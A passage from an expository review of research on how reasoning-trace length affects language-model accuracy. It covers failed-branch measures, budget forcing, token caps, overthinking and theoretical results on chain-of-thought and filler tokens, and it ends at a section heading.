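Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review were standing in for something more basic, namely how much of a trace the model spent on approaches it later abandoned. To measure this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph. Each distinct reasoning step is a node, and an edge joins two steps if the second uses a result from the first. When the model gives up on one approach and tries another, the new attempt branches off from the step where the abandoned one began. Claude also marks each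 step as successful or failed. The Failed-Step Fraction (FSF) is

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

A trace of 20 steps, five of them in abandoned branches, has a failed-step fraction (FSF) of 0.25. "Failed" means abandoned, not incorrect, so a trace that goes straight to a wrong answer can have an FSF of zero.

A lower FSF was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models in both subjects, a more consistent result than those for length and review. The timing of the first failure made little difference. In mathematics, nearly all the models were also more accurate when the shortest path from the problem to the answer had more steps. Better traces therefore tended to have more steps on the way to the answer and fewer in dead ends, rather than simply the least reasoning.

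Feng and colleagues then ran two tests that they describe as causal. In the selection test, they drew 64 traces per problem and kept only the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF. This beat a random choice by about 5 to 13 points on AIME 2025 and helped every model on GPQA Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, generally helped less. On HARP, the Qwen models' accuracy fell to zero under those two rules, possibly because Qwen had trained on the same questions.

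Selecting among finished traces by FSF is useful in practice, but it is a weak causal test because it doesn't change the traces. The result confirms only that FSF predicts which traces are right, and abandoned branches could predict wrong answers without causing them.

The editing test is stronger because it changes the trace itself. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and cut each one off after its first or last failed branch. They had the model continue eight times with the branch left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer:

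| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The versions share the same earlier reasoning, so leaving the failed attempt in the text does lower accuracy. Replacing it with a summary kept most of the gain in three of the four cases, which suggests that the full text usually lowers accuracy more than the knowledge that the attempt failed.

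But all of these traces had ended in wrong answers. In a successful trace, ruling out one approach may lead the model to the right one, so deleting that branch could make the answer less accurate. Feng and colleagues also didn't delete equally long stretches of successful work for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from the failure and how much from the extra text.

### Where length matters

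*To Think or Not to Think* found that length matters on the questions a model solves in more than 25% and at most 75% of its attempts. The paper's counts imply that only 36 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 were in this range for Qwen3-1.7B, and 23 for the larger Qwen3-8B.

This is partly arithmetic, since a model that solves a question 98% of the time has an accuracy that can barely vary with length. At the other extreme, the analysis left out questions with fewer than three correct answers in 64 attempts, so it can't show whether a model would solve a question it currently never solves if its trace were much longer.

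Other tests fit this pattern. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly and almost always failed on numbers of more than twelve, however long its reasoning trace was. On several AIME problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as the traces got longer. Su and colleagues ranked ten answers to each question from shortest to longest. For a small model distilled from R1, the second-shortest answers were the most accurate on MATH, and the fourth-shortest were the most accurate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For DeepScaler on MATH, the shortest answers were the most accurate.

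As models improve, more of a benchmark's questions become easy for them, so the relationship between trace length and accuracy may weaken even if longer traces are just as useful on harder problems elsewhere.

### The best length

If accuracy rises and then falls as answers get longer, the best length is somewhere in between. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) estimated it for Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH. The paper measured length in reasoning steps rather than tokens, using 60 solutions per question that were generated to vary in length as much as possible. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the best length tended to be greater on questions that were harder for it (correlation 0.57).

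The largest model was up to 40 points more accurate at its best length than at its longest. That figure is probably too high, because Wu and colleagues picked the best length from the same results. With 60 solutions spread over many lengths, some lengths will do well by luck.

They explain the best length with a simple model of addition. Suppose a problem contains $T$ additions, and a language model of capability $M$ solves it in $N$ equal steps. Two things can go wrong at each step. The language model may choose the wrong sub-problem, with probability $T/C$, where $C$ is the maximum difficulty that its training covered. It may also get the sub-problem wrong, with probability $T/(NM)$, which is higher when each step contains more additions and lower when the model is more capable. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so accuracy is

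$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The best number of steps is

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

Here $W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which finds the $w$ for which $we^w$ equals a given number.

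For example, with the invented values $T = 12$, $M = 24$, $C = 1{,}200$ and $\alpha = 1$, accuracy is 49.5% for one step, 55.1% for two, 56.3% for four, 55.1% for eight and 43.8% for 32. The first few splits help because they make each step much easier. Later splits make the steps only slightly easier, while each extra step adds another 1% chance of choosing the wrong sub-problem.

Halving the capability to $M = 12$ doubles the best number of steps from four to eight, because a weaker model needs smaller steps to keep the same risk of error. Doubling the number of additions to 24 instead raises the best number from four to six. A harder problem has more work to divide up, but the model is also more likely to choose the wrong sub-problem at each step, which favours fewer steps. The best number of steps therefore rises less than proportionally with difficulty.

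Wu and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on addition problems and set the number of additions per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps and 68% with 24 steps. Because the researchers controlled the length, this is better causal evidence than sorting a model's natural answers by length, though only for a very simple task. Similarly, *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a length at which accuracy peaks across a range of models and ten reasoning tasks, and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory to predict that more capable models need shorter traces.

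The main weakness of the addition model is its assumption that every mistake is fatal. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as another way to divide up a task, but a model checks its work to repair earlier mistakes. If later steps can repair mistakes, extra steps can make the final answer more reliable, and accuracy may start falling much later or not at all. The Qwen2.5 models also weren't trained for long-form reasoning, and a 14-step solution is far shorter than a 10,000-token trace. The formula explains why a best length can exist, but it can't be used to find that length for a current reasoning model.

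### Correcting for length

Trace length can distort other measurements too. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, asked whether reasoning models simply do more of the same computation on harder problems. They examined hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a model computes internally at each token, and treated the sequence of hidden states as a path. The directness of a path is the straight-line distance between its ends divided by the total distance travelled:

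$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at point $t$ on the path, and $T$ is the last point. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. A random walk of 100 steps typically ends about 10 steps from its start, giving a directness of 0.1, while one of 10,000 steps ends about 100 steps away, giving 0.01.

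On 500 competitive programming problems, mostly from Codeforces, six reasoning models had a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness, so harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths. After Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the directness that length alone would predict, the median became +0.41. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was −0.04. The difference was smaller in mathematics, at +0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the others, and there was almost no difference on logic problems, at +0.26 and +0.24.

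These correlations concern the shape of the internal computation, so they don't show whether longer traces are more accurate. They do suggest that, at least in programming, reasoning training changes more than how much a model writes. But difficulty affects length, so the corrected figure isn't the total effect of difficulty. The study presents it as an association without a known cause.

### Long traces as a symptom

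Even among traces for the same question, a long trace may be long because the attempt was already failing, so its length doesn't show that the extra tokens were wasted.

Long reasoning traces can be less accurate than short ones even when the extra tokens raise accuracy. Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times. In 70 attempts it starts well and finishes after 2,000 tokens, with 63 correct answers. In the other 30 it starts badly, abandons its first approach after 4,000 tokens, and finishes after 8,000, with 12 correct answers. The short traces are 90% accurate and the long ones 40%. But stopping every attempt at 4,000 tokens would lose those 12 correct answers and reduce overall accuracy from 75% to 63%.

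Some direct evidence suggests that wrong traces differ from right ones in content as well as length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces while controlling for question, model and length. The wrong traces contained more hedging on one of the two tasks and more repetition on the other.

The editing test by Feng and colleagues suggests that a long trace can be both a symptom and a cause of failure. With the failed branches left in, DeepSeek-R1 recovered in 20.9% of continuations from the first failed branch but only 9.7% from the last, so recovery was less likely later in these unsuccessful attempts. Deleting the last failed branch raised the recovery rate from 9.7% to 23.8%, so much of the damage was still reversible at that point.

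## Experiments that cut reasoning short or force it to continue

Researchers can separate the effects of a long trace from its causes by setting the length themselves, either stopping the model before it has finished or making it continue past the point where it would have stopped.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in January 2025, while looking for the simplest way to reproduce o1's test-time curve. Their model, s1-32B, writes a reasoning trace, then a special marker that ends it, then its answer. Budget forcing controls that marker.

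To impose a cap, the software counts tokens as the model writes. If the count reaches the limit before the marker appears, the software inserts the marker, and the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. To extend a trace, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues as if it had written the word itself. The software can do this any number of times. In one example, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

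Forcing the model to keep reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues tried two, four and six continuations, and accuracy had levelled off by six.

The added word made some difference. With two continuations, the model solved one more AIME problem when the word was "Wait", but no more when it was "Hmm" or "Alternatively". Blocking the marker without adding a word left the AIME score unchanged but lowered MATH-500 from 93.0% to 90.2% and GPQA Diamond from 57.6% to 55.1%. These are small differences on single runs, but they suggest that the effect of a forced continuation depends on more than the number of extra tokens.

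The same paper shows that cutting traces short affects accuracy differently from selecting traces that are naturally short. Besides capping s1-32B's traces, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the model repeatedly until it wrote a trace under a given limit. Getting traces under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 tries. Accuracy fell as they raised this limit, whereas it rose as they raised the cap. They suspect that naturally short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start. A cap doesn't select for those attempts, because it shortens every trace that exceeds it.

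### Caps on four models

Wu tested the two parts of budget forcing, the caps and the added "Wait," separately, again on AIME 2024. The five models were s1-32B, its base model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate R1's traces). The distilled model kept reasoning when told to stop and answer, so Wu could cap only the other four.

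Accuracy rose with the cap in all four models, though only two of them, s1-32B and DeepSeek-V3, had been trained on traces from reasoning models. A rising curve under caps therefore doesn't show that a model has had reasoning training or that it is good at the problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy clearly rose with the cap, yet it solved few of the problems at any cap.

The models differed in how much their reasoning could be cut before they lost correct answers. The two Qwen models began to lose them once the cap was about 100 tokens below the length they needed, while s1-32B sometimes still answered correctly with only a third of its trace. Wu's explanation is that models with long traces often reach the answer early and then go over it again.

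### Why a cap almost guarantees a rising curve

Let $L$ be the number of tokens a model would write on a problem without a cap. Its accuracy at cap $b$ is

$$A(b) = P(L \le b \text{ and the answer is correct}) + P(L > b \text{ and the forced guess is correct})$$

Raising the token cap cannot lower the share of problems the model finishes correctly, because a trace that fits within 2,000 tokens also fits within 4,000. It may lower the share answered correctly by a forced guess, since the cap interrupts fewer traces. Overall accuracy falls only if the guesses forced at the lower cap are more accurate than the answers the same traces would give with more tokens.

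In an invented case, a model attempts ten problems. It solves two after 1,000 tokens, two after 2,000, two after 4,000 and two after 8,000. It also finishes the last two at 8,000 tokens but gets them wrong. Any answer it is forced to give before it finishes reasoning is wrong.

| Cap (tokens) | Finished correctly | Finished wrongly | Cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 20% |
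| 2,000 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 4,000 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% |

Each doubling of the token cap adds 20 percentage points to accuracy, up to a cap of 8,000 tokens. Extending this straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 100% accuracy at 16,000 tokens, but accuracy stays at 80% because every trace has already ended. The model's reasoning is the same at every cap, and accuracy rises only because more traces finish. The rise is a straight line because the lengths of the correct traces happen to be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

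The slope also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. If each forced guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, as a blind guess does on a four-option multiple-choice test, expected accuracy would be 40%, 55%, 70% and 80% at the first four caps. The curve would be much flatter even though the traces are identical. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right, which helps make capped AIME curves steep.

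A cap may also exaggerate how much a small budget reduces accuracy, because the model isn't told about the cap in advance. A model told it had 2,000 tokens might skip checking and answer directly. Muennighoff and colleagues tried stating the limit in the prompt, but s1-32B couldn't count its own tokens reliably and stayed within the limit in only two of five tests.

The budget still affects accuracy under a cap. In the invented case, lowering the cap from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 reduces accuracy by 20 points. But the curve covers only budgets below the lengths the model already writes, and forecasting the effect of a larger budget requires results above those lengths.

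### What "Wait" adds

Forced continuation tests that part of the curve, and Wu found little improvement there. With s1-32B, accuracy was fairly steady for the first four continuations, then went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Even while accuracy was steady, some answers changed. After one "Wait", the model solved one problem and missed another, and after two, it missed the first and solved the second. Wu illustrates this oscillation with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first picks 9.11, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after the next.

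For the other four models, Wu added "Wait" to the finished response and sent the whole conversation back, twice. The table gives averages over three runs, or two for DeepSeek-V3, all in percent:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen-32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 28.3 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 77.8 |
| Accuracy after one "Wait" | 30.0 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 77.8 |
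| Accuracy after two | 30.0 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 77.8 |
| Same answer after one | 85.0 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 98.9 |
| Same answer after two | 98.3 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 97.8 |
| Whole response repeated word for word after two | 86.7 | 12.0 | 1.1 | 55.6 |

The largest gain, 3.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, amounts to three more correct answers in 90 attempts. The strongest model did not improve. DeepSeek-V3 mostly copied its previous response, often after an opening such as "Let's re-check this". Wu tried to reduce the repetition by raising the sampling temperature to about 2. Copying became rarer, but accuracy before any "Wait" was added fell in all four models, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved no problems.

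Many of the extra tokens in this experiment contained no new reasoning. That is a good reason not to generate them, but it also means we can learn little from the experiment about what effect new reasoning would have had.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed forced continuation much further. They tested three small models distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy rose at first and then fell. In their main example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% on GSM8K at its normal average of 385 tokens, 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and 70.3% at 15,980.

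They argue that even the early rise is largely an illusion, because forced thinking mainly makes a model's answers more scattered. Their simple model treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers have mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The reward follows a bell curve that peaks at the correct answer, $\mu_r$, and has variance $\sigma_r^2$. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_m^2)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_r-\mu_m)^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_m^2)}\right)$$

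If the model's typical answer is off target, a little scatter brings more of its answers close to the correct one, but a lot of scatter spreads them too widely. The average reward peaks at $\sigma_m^2 = (\mu_r-\mu_m)^2 - \sigma_r^2$. For example, if the typical answer is 2 units from the target and $\sigma_r = 1$, the average reward is 0.072 when $\sigma_m^2$ is 0.25, 0.121 when it is 3, and 0.074 when it is 24. But if the typical answer is within $\sigma_r$ of the target, more scatter always lowers the average reward.

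To check the idea, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers match and grows as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, it first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. It then rose to 3.0 while accuracy fell to 78.3%, about 5 points below the score at the normal length.

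Scatter probably explains much of the decline, but it doesn't explain the rise on GSM8K well. The model already got 82% of the problems right there. Its typical answer to those problems is correct, so extra scatter can only do harm. On the rest, chance alone is unlikely to turn a wrong number into the right one. The 5-point gain therefore more likely includes some real corrections.

Ghosal and colleagues also split the same number of tokens across parallel traces. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, a single extended trace scored about 12 points below the model's normal accuracy, while a majority vote over many separate traces scored about 10 points above it. Extra compute therefore still helped this model when it was used for separate attempts.

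Some of the damage seems to come from the text that accumulates. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) forced two of the same distilled models to continue 100 times or more on five benchmarks. With ordinary budget forcing, accuracy peaked after two continuations, at 7% above normal for the smaller model and 9% for the larger, and then declined. When the models could see only the question, the original trace and the shortest continuation so far, accuracy held at about 14% above normal for the smaller model and 10% for the larger, even after 100 continuations.

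This fits the editing test by Feng and colleagues, where deleting a failed branch made the rest of the trace more accurate. But shorter continuations may also be better ones, so part of the gain could come from generating 100 continuations and keeping the shortest, much as parallel sampling makes many attempts and keeps a good one.

### Reaching the right answer and leaving it

Cutting the same trace at many points shows how a model's answer changes along the way. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each finished trace into steps at its line breaks. After every step they added a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer, and then recorded the answer it gave. Most of their tests used models that read images, but they also tested two on text alone. The table gives percentages of questions:

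| Model and benchmark | Correct with no reasoning | Correct after the full trace | Correct at some point, wrong at the end | Correct if stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 33.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 20.3 | 84.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 33.3 | 72.2 |

On 20% to 33% of the questions, the model gave the right answer at some point in its trace but ended on a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking.

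The large apparent gain in the last column depends on stopping each trace at its first right answer, which nobody can do without the answer key. The score also counts lucky guesses. Qwen3 averaged about 370 steps on AIME 2025 and 125 on GPQA, which has only four options per question, so a model that wavers between options has many chances to land on the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guessing should then be worst on multiple-choice questions, but in their image tests the rate of harmful overthinking was 11% on those and 24% on free-form questions. The reply is fair, although free-form questions may also be harder.

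They also tried ending the trace once the answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row, a rule that needs no answer key. Averaged over the image models, waiting for five unchanged steps roughly halved the length of the traces and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two shortened them by 70% and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The share of questions where the model reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and 14.1%, respectively. Presumably some traces leave the right answer and later return to it, and the rule stopped them before they returned.

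The later reasoning therefore corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. The earlier columns of the table also show a net gain, with full traces scoring 19 to 33 points higher than immediate answers. A model can lose many right answers by continuing and still be more accurate overall.

A capped curve would fall only with losses like these, and one recent study found a clear case. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models what a speaker means by a sentence such as "Some boys play". In everyday speech this suggests that not all of the boys play, but in strict logic it is still true if they all do. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 37 percentage points more often with a cap of 128 tokens than with no reasoning, and 5 points more often with a cap of 512. It chose that reading less often than with no reasoning when the cap was 1,024 tokens (22 points)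 or when there was no cap (28 points). Its traces typically start with the everyday reading and later switch to the logical one.

Of the 40 open models in the study, 30 interpreted "some" or "or" more literally, as in logic, when they reasoned. This isn't a loss of accuracy in the usual sense, because both the everyday and logical readings are acceptable. But if a benchmark counted the everyday reading as correct, Qwen3-8B's score would rise up to about 128 tokens and then fall sharply, while a benchmark that counted the logical reading as correct would show nearly the reverse.

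### Is "Wait" a fair test?

Forcing a model to keep reasoning is an unusual intervention, so its failure to improve accuracy is arguably weak evidence about reasoning the model produces without being forced.

Experimenters add "Wait" when the model tries to stop reasoning, which is usually when it has settled on an answer. If models stop at sensible points, the next thousand tokens will improve accuracy much less than the thousand before them. "Wait" may therefore add little accuracy even if the earlier reasoning added a lot.

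In the traces these models learned from, "Wait" often introduces a correction, so adding it probably makes the model more likely to revise its answer, even when the answer is right. Late revision is associated with wrong answers even in traces that haven't been artificially extended. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that correct traces on AIME problems tend to backtrack early, while wrong ones are still backtracking near the end. In the last stretch of the trace, backtracking was roughly five times as likely in wrong traces as in correct ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that wrong traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct traces of similar length. Forcing "Wait" onto a finished trace therefore gives it a feature typical of wrong traces, though these correlations don't show that late backtracking causes the errors.

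The choice of models also matters. Most of these experiments used small models that learned to reason by imitating a larger one. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether forcing longer reasoning would work better on a model trained by reinforcement learning. The answer may depend on the length limit used in that training, since forcing can push a model past any length it reached in training.

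I think the objection succeeds against the strong claim that thinking longer is useless. But it doesn't show that anyone can make a trained model more accurate by forcing it to keep reasoning, which was the practical hope behind budget forcing. On the models tested so far, doing this raises accuracy by a few points at most, and then lowers it by more than it had gained.

The objection about unnatural wording applies less to caps on reasoning. Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at 1,024 tokens, either with a phrase that mentions limited time or with the end marker alone. The model's use of the everyday reading of "some" fell by 22 points with the phrase and 24 points without it.

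### Assigned and realised length

Researchers can also use a less forceful method and ask for a certain length before the model starts. They then control the assigned length, which is the length given in the instruction, but the model still determines the realised length. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) shows how much it matters which of the two they analyse.

Bogdan gave 45 questions to seven models, ranging from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions: answer directly, reason in at most three steps, reason in about seven, reason in about fifteen, or reason with no limit. This produced 7,875 responses. The main comparison was between the direct answer and the other four combined, so "long" here means any reasoning at all.

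Of the 45 questions, 31 had no settled answer. These included long-range political forecasts and questions about invented institutions, and Bogdan scored only "cannot be determined" as correct. Accuracy on them fell with each instruction in the list, from 77.1% for direct answers to 62.1% with no limit. On the other 14, which were arithmetic and probability questions with definite answers, the average change was less than 2 points. After adjusting for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimated that reasoning lowered accuracy on the unsettled questions by 17.3 points, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 25.5.

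The statistical model measures how much worse reasoning is for unsettled questions than for definite ones, on a log-odds scale. A negative number means that reasoning does relatively more harm on the unsettled questions. The sign depends on how length enters the analysis:

| Measure of length | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Assigned length (reason or answer directly) | −0.69 |
| Realised number of steps | +0.42 |
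| Realised number of steps, with assigned length as an instrument | −0.53 |

The units differ between the rows, so only the signs are comparable. The experiment suggests that longer reasoning was less helpful on the unsettled questions than on the definite ones. Realised length, the number of steps the models wrote, suggests the opposite, but it depends partly on how an attempt is going, whereas Bogdan fixed the instruction before the model wrote anything. The realised-length result also changed from +0.42 to −0.39 when Bogdan counted steps by paragraph rather than by sentence.

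An instrument is a variable that changes the supposed cause and has no other connection with the outcome. It lets an analyst use only the variation in length that the experimenter created. Suppose the instrument is an instruction to reason, which raises a model's average from 2 steps to 12 and lowers its accuracy from 70% to 60%. Dividing the 10 lost points by the 10 added steps gives a loss of 1 point per step. The calculation excludes differences in length between attempts under the same instruction, which may reflect how well each attempt was going.

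The method works only if the instruction affects accuracy solely through the number of steps, which is doubtful here. The fifteen-step instruction also told the model to consider "multiple angles", which could lead it away from "cannot be determined" whatever the length. Switching from a bare answer to written reasoning changes the kind of response as well as its length. The estimate for assigned length is safer because it measures the effect of the whole instruction and so doesn't need this assumption, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

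The main result also supports a narrower claim than "reasoning hurts". A model that reasons its way to "no" on a political forecast may have made a defensible prediction, but it scores zero. The drop was clear in the three Qwen models, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude, and reversed in Phi-3.5. In a stricter analysis that let the effect of reasoning vary by question, the probability that the overall estimate was negative fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% threshold Bogdan had set in advance. The definite questions were too easy to show much benefit from reasoning, since the arithmetic was only one- and two-digit multiplication. Bogdan also included no models built for long reasoning and capped every response at 2,048 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model often writes on a single AIME problem.

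## Whether extra tokens help regardless of what they say

Forcing a model to continue with "Wait" often makes it repeat itself, so those experiments can't show whether extra tokens help simply because the model does some computation for each one. If that is why they help, a longer trace is more accurate because it contains more computation, and its wording matters little. The theoretical argument for this view starts with how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text.

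A transformer passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation for a token use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. A model with 60 layers can therefore do about 60 dependent steps, each needing the result of the previous one, before it produces the next token. This limit is the same for easy and hard questions. But each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and another 60 steps can build on it.

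### What intermediate tokens make computable

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model writes before answering. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

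The left side means that if a simple computer (a Turing machine) can solve a problem in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it with about $t(n)$ tokens. The right side limits the gain, because a transformer with that many tokens can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with about $t(n)+\log n$ units of memory. A second upper bound limits the time the Turing machine would need for these problems to roughly $t(n)^2+n^2$ steps.

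| Tokens written before answering | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which are highly parallel |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. The proofs use an idealised form of attention, and the gap between the first row and the third depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

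In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. With $T$ intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks that probably have to be done in sequence. A few layers were enough when the models used intermediate tokens, but without them the models needed many layers or failed altogether.

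One of these tasks was combining rearrangements. Suppose a model starts with the letters ABCDE and is told to swap the first two, move the last to the front, and swap the second and fifth. A model that writes out each result gets BACDE, then EBACD, then EDACB. Each step needs only the latest row and the next instruction, so the same few layers can handle a list of any length. A model that has to answer immediately must combine all the instructions within its fixed stack of layers.

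A deep model could handle more instructions than this suggests by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes only about ten rounds for 1,000 instructions. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for iterated squaring, another of the tasks. The theorems apply as the input grows without limit, and a list might have to be very long to exceed the capacity of a 60-layer model. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

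These theorems are the best support for treating tokens as computation, but they don't support the idea that the words are irrelevant. In the example, the written rows help because they contain the intermediate results. If the model wrote five arbitrary letters each time, it wouldn't have the results it needs for the next step. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that, on two synthetic tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used its written tokens to store intermediate values, much as a program uses variables.

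### Why blank tokens add width but not depth

Researchers can separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the tokens say by using filler, which is text such as a row of dots that is the same for every question. The model does a full pass through its layers for each dot, so filler adds computation without adding information.

The dots add only parallel computation. They are known in advance, so the model can process them at the same time, and in each layer the computation at each dot can use only results from the layer below. Reading 100 dots gives a 60-layer model 6,000 more layer operations, but the longest chain of dependent steps is still 60. If the model writes 100 tokens of its own choosing, each can carry a result back to the first layer, and the chain can grow to about 6,000 steps. Dots carry no result back even if the model writes them itself, because they are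 always the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later proved, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Blank tokens therefore can't take a transformer of fixed depth beyond the first row of the table, but they can still help within that row. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that some transformers can solve more problems with blank tokens than without them. They also found that a two-layer transformer could learn to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s when it had blank tokens, but apparently not otherwise.

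### Early experiments with pauses and dots

The first large test was *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, October 2023), which trained models with a "pause" token that carried no information. A model with a billion parameters did better on eight of nine tasks when both its initial training and its fine-tuning included pauses. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a supplied text, and by 8 points on a test of common sense, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on the word problems in GSM8K. When only the fine-tuning included pauses, the results were mixed, and the GSM8K score fell.

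Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task that can be done in parallel. Given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the model has to say whether any three entries add up to zero when each digit is added separately and carries are ignored. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because both columns add up to 10, which leaves 0 when the carry is dropped. The model can add a different pair of entries at each dot, all at the same time, because no pair's sum depends on another's. The next layer can then check whether any remaining entry completes a triple.

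On inputs with 12 entries, a small four-layer transformer got every answer right with dots. The version without dots got 66% right, close to chance, despite training for five times as long. On a second task, dots raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% the model reached with written steps.

But the models learned to use the dots only if their training also included written solutions whose steps could be worked out in parallel. Training on dots alone gave no benefit, and in eight of nine runs, adding written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. Most human reasoning text has this kind of dependence, which seemed to explain why earlier tests had found no gain from filler in Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

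### Filler in larger models

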